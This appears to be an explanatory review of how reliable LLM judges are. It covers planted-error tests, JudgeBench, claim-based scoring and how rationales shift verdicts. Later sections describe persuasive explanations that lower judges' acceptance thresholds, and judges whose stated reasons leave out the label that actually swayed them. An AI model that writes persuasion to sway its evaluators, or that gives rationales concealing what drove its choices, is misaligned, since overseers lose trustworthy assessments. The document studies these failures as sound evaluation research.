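A quality score combines correctness with other criteria, so a judge can recognize an error and still score the wrong answer higher than a correct one. For example, if correctness, completeness and clarity have equal weight, a polished wrong answer that gets 1, 5 and 5 averages 3.7, while a terse correct answer that gets 5, 3 and 2 averages 3.3.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) proposed a strict order of priorities instead. A judge should check whether each answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if the answers are equal on both counts. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant. "Madrid" would beat "Barcelona" however well written the wrong answer was. Good style therefore can't make up for a false answer, as it can with a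 weighted average.

In practice, the weights vary from judge to judge. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and also compare them on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They then found the weights that best predicted each judge's overall choices:

> P(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here each d records which answer the judge thought had more of an attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Gemma-4-31B's choices depended more on how well an answer followed instructions than on its correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B's more on empathy than on correctness. These weights describe a judge's choices, not the computation inside the model. Several others of the 87 attributes also concern truth, so the weight on correctness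 alone may understate how much truth mattered.

Judges can also fail to notice factual errors. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because disagreeing about accuracy is one reason to prefer different answers. But checking a claim also takes knowledge that the text may not contain, whereas fluency, length and a confident tone are visible in the text. Tan and colleagues warn that human raters have the same difficulty with hard questions, and may favor an answer because it is longer or seems more plausible.

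Cao and colleagues also kept each judge's attribute comparisons but replaced its weights with ones fitted to each dataset's labels. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how the judges weighted the attributes. However, the labels in 11 of the 17 datasets were preferences, so the gain isn't purely in factual accuracy.

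### Errors planted in good answers

Planting an error in a good answer tests a judge directly, because the rest of the answer stays the same. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* with KUDGE, a Korean and English dataset for testing automated judges. They took answers that people had rated above 4 out of 5, and an annotator put false information into a word, sentence or paragraph of each. They kept only the 54 altered answers in which all three human reviewers recognized the error.

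Two LLM judges and two reward models then compared each altered answer with the original. A reward model is trained on preference data to give answers a numeric score, usually without writing reasons. The table also shows the accuracy of all four on KUDGE's 818 ordinary pairs, in which people had rated one answer above 3 and the other 2 or lower.

| Evaluator | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a planted error |
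|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 66.7% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B (reward model) | 89.1% | 42.6% |
| FsfairX-RM-8B (reward model) | 90.2% | 38.9% |

There were only 54 pairs, so the reward models' results are not clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. But all four evaluators did much worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones, and the evaluator that did best on ordinary pairs was the worst at rejecting planted errors. So an evaluator that agreed well with people about overall quality could still miss a false claim.

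The judges' rationales were less reliable than their choices. GPT-4o preferred the original in 36 pairs but identified the planted error in only 26, so at least 10 of its correct choices lacked the right reason. It also made up a difference between the answers in 13 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 16.

When the judges evaluated the altered answers one at a time, each identified the error in only 9 of the 54. Small changes were the hardest to catch. Of the 34 answers with an altered word, GPT-4o caught the error in one and Claude in none. Son and colleagues counted how often the judges mentioned the error instead of comparing scores, because they had no rule for how many points to deduct for each error. The test therefore doesn't measure how much the errors lowered the scores.

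*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that measured the scores themselves. This extended paper was published in September 2026, but the results date from 2025. The experiment used 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers taken mostly from Wikipedia. For each question, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of the reference answer and four versions with progressively more false details. Six open-weight judges, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, were given the reference answer and scored each version's factual correctness from 1 to 5.

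The researchers compared these direct scores with pipelines that check a text claim by claim. One pipeline, from the evaluation software RAGAS, combines two shares:

> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and R is the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports. If both are 0.8, F1 is 0.8. If an answer contains only true claims but leaves out half of the reference, P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67.

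Kendall's τ would be −1 if the scores fell every time the number of errors rose. It ranged from −0.70 to −0.86 for the direct scores and from −0.94 to −0.96 for the three pipelines. Llama-3.3-70B appeared in both groups, which makes the comparison fairer. τ was −0.86 when it scored the text directly and −0.94 when it only split the text into claims and a small model that specializes in comparing statements checked them.

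This result supports checking claims separately, but part of the pipelines' advantage may arise because a five-point score produces more ties than a score based on the share of many claims. The judges were also small or old by late 2026 standards. Their prompt asked about factual correctness, not quality, so the experiment shows that direct scores can track errors imperfectly even when the judge doesn't have to weigh facts against style.

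As with the Sydney paragraph, a count of errors doesn't show whether an answer is right. One of the test questions asks whom the United States won its independence from. The first three altered versions get dates and other details wrong but still say that the colonies were no longer under British rule. The last version changes this to Spanish rule. A judge asked whether the text answers the question correctly could reasonably pass every version except the last, while a good claim-based score would fall with each version.

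Gharsallah and colleagues also cite FBI, a 2024 benchmark of 2,400 deliberately damaged answers. On average, LLM judges missed the damage in more than half of them, but did better when they had a reference answer.

### Pairs with one correct answer

JudgeBench uses mistakes that a model made while trying to answer correctly, instead of planted ones. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions that had at least one correct and one incorrect response, and paired one of each. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42). Because the same model wrote both responses, their styles are similar and give the judge few clues about which is correct.

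Each judge saw every pair in both orders. It received credit for choosing the correct response twice, or for choosing it once and declaring a tie once. A judge that guessed independently each time and never declared a tie would score only 25%, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the judge favored wrong answers.

Kalra and Tang list scores of 56.6% for GPT-4o, 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.4% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, all from 2024. The pairs may have been especially hard for GPT-4o, since they came from questions it had answered inconsistently. In Cao and colleagues' September 2026 results, Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 93.5%. The two sets of results may differ in their prompts, selection of pairs and treatment of inconsistent choices, but a difference this large probably reflects much better judges, which makes the early scores a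 poor guide to current models.

In 2024, Son and colleagues also built pairs of correct and incorrect answers from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Four reward models chose the correct answer in only 10 to 27% of the pairs. Son and colleagues suggest the models were too small for such questions. But a model that couldn't tell the answers apart would be right about half the time, so the wrong answers probably had some feature that these models had learned to reward.

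A high JudgeBench score shows that a judge can recognize the correct answer when both answers are similar in style, but not whether it would still choose that answer if the wrong one were much better written and the prompt asked about overall quality.

### Three questions on the same scale

The wording of the question can change what a score measures even when the judge, the text and the scale stay the same. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested this in November 2026 with explanations of denied requests, including applications for public benefits. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States, but its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial.

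Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But the explanation was useless as advice. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

Arunkumar V encoded the rules in a program that could check whether any change to the facts named in an explanation would reverse the decision. Three judges then rated 2,800 explanations by 20 models, all for requests with several possible reasons for denial. A single prompt asked for three ratings from 1 to 5:

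- whether the stated reasons were true of the case;
- whether changing exactly the facts named, and nothing else, would get the request approved;
- how good the explanation was overall for the person who was denied.

Arunkumar V compared the ratings with the program's results using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of good items accepted against the share of bad items accepted at every cut-off. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half.

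Suppose three explanations that would work get ratings of 5, 4 and 4, and two that wouldn't work get 4 and 2. Pairing each working explanation with each non-working one gives six pairs. The working explanation has the higher rating in four pairs and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (4 + 1)/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means perfect separation.

AUROC measures discriminability without requiring anyone to choose a cut-off. If the ratings follow the two equal bell curves described earlier, then:

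> AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4, and an AUROC of 0.97 to a d′ of about 2.7.

The last three columns of the table show how well each rating separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't.

| Judge | Share rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, quality |
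|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges could have rated the truth of the reasons accurately and still produced these low values, because an explanation that names one of three real reasons deserves a high rating for truth even though acting on it would fail. When the program itself checked whether explanations named a real reason, the result predicted the outcome no better than chance (0.49). For requests with only one reason for denial, the same check reached 0.93 on explanations by the smaller open models. Checking for a true reason is therefore a good substitute for checking the outcome only when there is a single reason for denial.

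The judges may also have been poor at assessing the reasons. Their ratings barely matched the program's check for a real reason, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. But the ratings and the check don't measure quite the same thing, because an explanation can contain only true statements and still leave out part of the reason for the denial.

The quality rating did far better than the rating for true reasons, even though the quality question was vaguer. This was partly because the quality question came immediately after the outcome question, so the judge had just assessed whether the advice would work. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 of the explanations again with one question per call, the AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89. The AUROC for the outcome question was 0.97 alone and 0.96 in the joint prompt.

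An AUROC of 0.89 is still high. The quality question mentioned the person who was denied, which may have led the judge to consider whether the explanation was useful. The judge may also have preferred more detailed explanations. Among explanations of the same denial, the number of facts cited predicted success with an AUROC of 0.87, so this preference would have helped here, though it would not help if the extra details were false.

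The program was lenient, because it accepted an explanation if any change to the named facts could work, even one the explanation didn't suggest. It also relied on another language model to identify which facts each explanation named. In a hand check of 200 explanations, the model's labels led to the same result as human labels 95% of the time.

All three ratings used the same five-point scale, so the differences between them came from the questions and their order. For GPT-6 Luna, changing the question raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.97. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with security reports, replacing the criteria changed the results far more than changing the format did. But a better question doesn't help every judge equally. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67 on the outcome question, which Arunkumar V could discover only by comparing its ratings with the program's results.

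### Cutting a score into a verdict

Applying a cut-off to a quality score gives a verdict on quality, not truth. In the earlier example, the polished wrong answer scored 3.7 and the terse correct one scored 3.3, so a cut-off of 3.5 would accept the wrong answer and reject the correct one. No cut-off could accept only the correct answer, because the wrong one scored higher.

Even when a score measures the right property, the treatment of middle scores can change the result. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) examined this with AI agents that plan a series of calls to software tools. Six judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order. A program scored the same aspects by comparing the plan with a known correct one. A judge's agreement on each aspect was one minus the difference between its score and the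 program's, so a judge that gave 0.5 when the program gave 1 received half credit.

The researchers then converted the judges' scores to yes or no, changing a 0.5 to 0 if the program's score was below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. The table gives the results when the judges were given the correct plan.

| Judge | Share of 0.5 scores | Agreement, original scores | Agreement, converted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
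| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

Converting the 0.5 scores changed the ranking of the judges. GPT-OSS-20B moved from fifth to first and GPT-5.4 from fourth to second, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.03. But the conversion used the program's score to decide what each 0.5 should become, so it counted every 0.5 as right. A judge that returned 0.5 for everything would have agreed perfectly with the program, and the two judges that used 0.5 most often gained the most.

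Verma and colleagues conclude that 0.5 scores contain useful information about a judge's uncertainty and recommend keeping the three-level scale. The conversion doesn't establish that the scores contain this information, because it took the missing information from the program. It does show that the rule for middle scores can determine which judge looks best, but not how the judges would rank under a rule an evaluator could actually use, or what they would have answered if the prompt had allowed only yes or no.

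An evaluator without the correct answers has to count every 0.5 as a pass or every 0.5 as a fail. The effect of that choice can be calculated from the counts Verma and colleagues published for two of the judges. If 0.5 is a pass, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes 99% of the items and GPT-OSS-20B passes 97%. If it is a fail, they pass 79% and 68%. The scores are the same in both cases, but the judges look lenient and almost interchangeable under the first rule and differ by about ten points under the second.

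The prompt can also move scores across a cut-off. When the judges couldn't see the correct plan, they were instructed to give a score of 1 unless they found a clear fault. Verma and colleagues changed this default to 0.5 for the most difficult requests. Agreement with the program rose by at most 1.0 percentage point for plans by the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for plans by the two weakest, which contained more errors. The original default set a low threshold for acceptance, similar to the hidden thresholds behind yes-or-no verdicts.

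Converting scores into pass/fail verdicts can also hide differences between judges. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026) compared cheap and expensive judges on mathematical proofs that people had scored. GPT-OSS-120B did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof passed, and it cost about a hundredth as much. But the expensive judges' scores followed the human scores more closely, with rank correlations of 0.715 for Opus and 0.704 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. A cheap judge may therefore be enough for deciding which proofs pass, but evaluators who need to rank proofs have some reason to pay for a stronger one.

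## How a rationale attached to an answer shifts judgements of it

Models often give a rationale with their answers, and a judge reads it as part of what it is judging. The rationale can supply evidence that helps the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones. It can also make the judge more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney because Parliament House is there. A judge that knows Parliament House is in Canberra can use the rationale to catch the error. But if the model's reason is that Sydney is the country's best-known city and main financial centre, the reason is true and makes the wrong answer look better supported without exposing the error. In signal detection terms, a rationale that helps the judge tell right answers from wrong ones raises discriminability (d′), while one that would make either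 look more convincing lowers the decision criterion (c).

### One answer with different explanations

Cai and colleagues measured both effects in October 2026, in the picture-question experiment described earlier. Their 14 judges saw the same pictures, questions and answers several times, and only the explanation changed. GPT-5.4 mini, which had produced the answers, also wrote three kinds of supporting explanation:

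- a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it wrote while producing the answer;
- a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, written afterwards;
- a persuasive version of the reasoning, using one of 41 techniques such as compliments, threats or appeals to experts.

One control was a vacuous explanation that mentioned "key visual elements" and careful analysis without describing anything in the picture. The other was a mismatched explanation, the chain of thought for a different question of the same type.

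The rejection rates in the table are averages over the 14 judges, and d′ and c are calculated from those averages.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
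| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The calculation for the first two rows is:

> no explanation: z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729
>
> d′ = −0.192 + 0.729 = 0.54
>
> c = ½(−0.192 − 0.729) = −0.46
>
> plain justification: z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.146
>
> d′ = −0.533 + 1.146 = 0.61
>
> c = ½(−0.533 − 1.146) = −0.84

Supporting explanations made the judges much more willing to accept an answer, but hardly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the three kinds of supporting explanation lowered c, the threshold for accepting an answer, by 0.39 to 0.45. They raised d′, which measures how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones, by only 0.04 to 0.09. Only the change in c is statistically clear. For plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from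 −0.16 to +0.26, so a moderate gain or loss is still possible. Cai and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each judge before averaging, which gives slightly different numbers from averaging the judges' acceptance rates first, because the z-transform is not linear.

The problem barely affected overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and 9 more of the 84 correct ones, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. But the share of all answers it accepted rose from 67% to 78%, although only 47% were correct.

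The explanations also reversed confident verdicts. A judge accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a supporting explanation. It accepted 10% when the explanation was vacuous, which gives a rough idea of how many verdicts change for other reasons.

An ordinary justification was enough to make judges reject fewer wrong answers, and persuasive language added nothing to this effect on average. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique produced, and their ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections.

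In the controls, vacuous explanations made the judges slightly stricter, so extra text alone can't account for the shift toward acceptance. Mismatched explanations made all 14 judges stricter, and the judges then rejected more than half of the correct answers on average. The judges were evidently responding to whether the explanation supported the answer, which is a poor guide to correctness here because GPT-5.4 mini could write a supporting explanation for any answer.

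Lack of knowledge only partly explains why persuasive explanations mislead judges. Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations still lowered the average rejection rate for deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%. The drop is about half as large as on the harder questions, so knowing the answer seems to give some protection.

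### The two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that did not become more lenient, but they responded differently. Gemini's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every kind of explanation except the mismatched one. Vacuous text had the same effect as a real justification, so the support an explanation gave the answer seems to have made no difference to Gemini's criterion.

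GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they came with plain justifications. It rejected 38.5% of wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and 16.7% of correct ones, down from 22.6%, and its d′ rose by 0.50. The judge may have used the justifications as evidence, but that cannot explain the whole gain, because its d′ also rose by 0.29 with vacuous explanations, which contain no evidence. Some of the gain may be due to chance, given the small number of answers.

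Luna was less resistant on another dataset, where judges had to identify objects in everyday scenes. Plain justifications lowered its rejection rate for wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%. The eight open-source judges' rejection rates fell by an average of 20 points, so the stronger commercial models were still much less affected.

### Long reasoning chains

Reasoning models produce much longer rationales, which give a judge more to check. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, April 2026) compared verdicts on answers with and without these rationales. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of their own. The study counted "uncertain" as a rejection.

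The table covers 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered 23.2% of them correctly. Each cell gives the figure for the answer alone, then the figure for the answer with its reasoning. The rejection rates are calculated from the published shares.

| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% |
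| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% |

Qwen3-8B accepted nearly everything once it saw the reasoning. The reasoning made DeepSeek and Claude stricter, but there is little sign that it made them more discerning. Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence, and the agreement figures for these two appear to support this. But Claude also rejected far more correct answers, and its agreement rose because most of the answers were wrong, which favours a strict judge. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek's would have risen only from 73% to 76%.

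On easy mathematics problems, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth from 75.2% to 94.6%. The rise came from leniency, because the judge accepted 99% of the answers and 94% of them were correct. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

Reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1 misled even the strong judges on factual questions. GPT-4o's agreement with the truth fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. Claude rejected far fewer wrong answers (37%, down from 88%) but more correct ones (22%, up from 8%), so a lower threshold for accepting answers can't explain its result. The reasoning made Claude worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, which is a more serious failure than the average shift in Cai and colleagues' experiment.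 Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks especially plausible and well structured, but they did not test this.

To test the effect of a less coherent chain, they added four true but irrelevant statements, including one about the Earth's orbit, to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. When the same statements came at the end, it fell only to 39.2%. The rate was 13.4% when one of the opening statements was false and 23.4% when all four were, so the number of errors had no consistent effect. As with the mismatched explanations, irrelevant text made judges more likely to reject answers that could still be correct.

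*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports a related test on mathematical solutions, which shows how much agreement between the reasoning and the answer matters. With only the final number changed, so that it contradicted the working, V4-Flash accepted 18% of the solutions and Qwen3.6 accepted 34%. With the working also changed to lead to the wrong number, they accepted 25% and 54%, even though these solutions contained more errors. Errors in the working that left the final answer correct made almost no difference to acceptance.

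*C2-Faith* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the text that the judge o4-mini wrote while checking altered reasoning steps. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to use phrases such as "directly follows" instead of identifying a contradiction. This is some evidence, though weak, that it accepted steps because they sounded right, since any judge that accepts a step will probably describe it in approving terms.

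Whether a rationale should affect a verdict depends on what the judge is asked. Tu and colleagues point out that a judge asked only about the final answer should not reject a correct answer for bad reasoning. The reasoning can be useful evidence, but checking it takes at least as much knowledge as checking the answer, so the judges that most need this evidence are the least able to use it.

### Plausibility ratings by people and models

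Rationales also shift graded scores. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using the five-point plausibility scale described earlier, from "impossible" to "very likely". They took 100 questions from two commonsense benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, and paired each question once with its official answer and once with a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote one short argument for and one against each of the 200 question-answer pairs, with instructions to defend the assigned side "no matter what".

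People gave 3,000 new ratings, with five for each pair shown with the argument for, five with the argument against, and five with both. Seventeen models gave another 13,600 ratings, and they also rated each pair without any argument. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (in a 32-billion-parameter version), so all of them are old by late 2026. The table shows how far the average rating moved from the rating without an argument. Each cell lists Social IQa first and CommonsenseQA second.

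| Argument shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Wrong | +0.47, +0.45 | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.82, +0.92 |
| For | Right | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.26, +0.25 | +0.42, +0.31 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.49, −0.45 | −0.74, −0.76 | −0.45, −0.47 |
| Against | Right | −1.39, −1.08 | −1.70, −1.74 | −1.09, −1.21 |
| Both | Wrong | +0.05, −0.17 | +0.16, +0.25 | +0.22, +0.30 |
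| Both | Right | −0.75, −0.65 | −0.60, −0.54 | −0.32, −0.36 |

Arguments for a wrong answer made it seem more plausible to both people and models, and the effect on models was about twice as large. Arguments for a right answer raised the models' ratings of it but lowered people's. On Social IQa, people rated right answers 4.10 on average without an argument and 3.84 with an argument in favor.

Palta and colleagues tentatively explain the drop using the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give no more information than necessary. If someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", a reader may infer that it is *at most* plausible and become less sure of it. They did not test this explanation. A forced or clumsy argument could also make a reader doubt an answer that had seemed obvious. The human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between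 the two groups of raters could account for some of the drop.

The human results for arguments in favor are also less certain than the others. The overall change in the distribution of people's ratings was statistically significant on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.001) but not on Social IQa (p = 0.069). Both tests combined right and wrong answers, whose ratings moved in opposite directions.

A higher rating for a wrong answer isn't always a mistake on this scale, because "wrong" in these benchmarks means less plausible than the official answer, not false. A dropped glass will probably break, but it could bounce off a trampoline, and an argument can reasonably remind a rater of such cases. The clearer problem is that the arguments made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. The gap between people's average ratings of the two fell from 1.76 to 1.03 points on Social IQa and from 1.94 to 1.05 on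 CommonsenseQA. The gap also shrank for both groups of models, partly because right answers were already near the top of the scale, with less room to rise.

### How verdicts and scores show the shift

Cai and colleagues repeated their experiment with six open-source judges and several response formats. On the 0–1 scale, the judge could return only 0 or 1, so its rating was in effect a verdict. The table gives average ratings as a percentage of the maximum, first without an explanation and then with a plain justification.

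| Format | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four labels | 55.5 → 69.6 | 68.5 → 83.3 |
| 0–1 | 64.9 → 76.9 | 82.7 → 89.4 |
| 0–3 | 66.3 → 79.1 | 81.9 → 91.4 |
| 0–10 | 66.5 → 79.0 | 81.6 → 91.4 |

A finer scale did not prevent justifications from inflating scores. Plain justifications raised the ratings of wrong answers by 12.0 points on the 0–1 scale and 12.5 points on the 0–10 scale. Correct answers gained less on all three numerical scales, so the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers narrowed from 15–18 points to about 12.

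A verdict on a single answer changes only when the judge's support for it crosses a threshold, so it can miss shifts that a graded score would show. Palta and colleagues' averages illustrate this if a rating of 3 ("plausible") or higher counts as acceptance. With an argument in favor, people's average rating for wrong answers on Social IQa rose from 2.34 to 2.81, which would still be a rejection. The OpenAI models' average rose from 2.26 to 3.14, which would turn a rejection into an acceptance. The verdicts would make people look unaffected and the models look completely persuaded, even though both averages rose.

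Scores can be used to measure the size of each change, but only by comparing ratings made with and without the argument. A reader who sees only a rating of 3.14 can't tell that the same answer would have received 2.26 on its own.

### Reducing the effect

Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence additions to the prompt, using ten judges and persuasive explanations.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
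|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, original prompt | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Warning that the explanation may cause bias | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The instruction to be conservative worked best, but it recovered only 6.0 of the 15.8 points lost. It also made the judges reject more correct answers, as expected from a higher threshold. Its effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, slightly above its rate without explanations, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell from 12.5% to 11.5%.

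Telling the judge to work out its own answer helped less, perhaps because the prompt still allowed it to output only a label. A fairer test would have the judge answer the question in a separate call before it sees the explanation. Letting judges write out their reasoning before the verdict reduced the effect of plain justifications on wrong answers only from 14.1 to 11.5 points on the four-label scale. It also raised the ratings of wrong answers even when no explanation was attached.

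The increase for wrong answers grew from 14.1 to 22.7 points when the prompt merged the answer and its justification into one response instead of labelling them separately.

An opposing argument can offset a one-sided rationale, but it doesn't restore the original judgement. When Palta and colleagues showed both arguments, ratings of wrong answers returned almost to their starting level, but ratings of right answers fell by 0.32 to 0.75 points. The judge also has to check what each side says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes a solution and another criticizes it before a judge decides. In 89 to 100% of the judges' wrong acceptances on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and repeated its worked examples without testing the rule on the test grid.

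If only the final answer matters, the simplest precaution is to remove the rationale before judging. This also removes any useful evidence the rationale contains, so it may not suit every judge. An evaluator can check by running the judge on labelled answers with and without rationales and comparing how many correct and wrong answers it rejects in each case.

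## How a judge's rationale affects people's trust in its verdict

An LLM judge can write a rationale for its verdict. People who check the judge's work often read the rationale, and it may make them more willing to accept the verdict even when it is wrong. What they can learn from the rationale depends partly on whether the judge wrote it before or after giving the verdict.

### Reasoning before a verdict, justification after it

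Reasoning that a judge writes before returning a verdict such as "incorrect" can affect that verdict, but anything it writes afterwards can't change the recorded verdict.

LLM judges sometimes change their conclusion as they write. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that small open judges such as Llama-3.1-8B began with one answer's letter but chose the other by the end of their explanation on 0 to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. In those cases, software that reads only the first letter would record the opposite of the judge's conclusion.

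The order in which a verdict and its justification appear on the screen can be misleading. Many reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they return a verdict and write a short justification, so the reader sees the justification but not the reasoning that preceded the verdict.

Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict doesn't reliably improve the verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges generally did worse on easy items when the prompt forbade reasoning, but the effect on hard items was mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Asking for a rationale before each verdict did not consistently improve agreement with people. The judges could also write rationales that supported verdicts contrary to human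 preferences, so a rationale that fits its verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared critiques written before the verdict with critiques written after it, using Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to judge answers to medical and science questions. Critiques written afterwards supported the verdict more often in seven of eight settings, as one would expect, since they only have to fit a verdict that already exists. Verdicts given before the critique were also the most accurate in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then base a wrong verdict on it.

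### Reasons that leave out the cause

A judge's rationale may not reveal what decided its verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's underlying computation, and treats its usefulness to readers separately. One way to test faithfulness is to change an irrelevant detail in the prompt, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions that detail.

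*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They chose between two answers in 100 pairs from ELI5, a set of questions with long explanatory answers. The prompt labelled one answer as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and the researchers then swapped the dates. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when it had the recent date and in 42 when it had the old one, so the dates alone changed its choice in at least 30 pairs. Labels naming an expert, a person or a language model as the author also shifted choices.

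In their reasons, the judges praised qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label. The prompt asked for the choice first and the reason second, so the judges were justifying choices they had already made. Reasoning written before a choice can also leave out what influenced it. The researchers cite earlier work in which reasoning models followed a hint about the answer but rarely acknowledged it.

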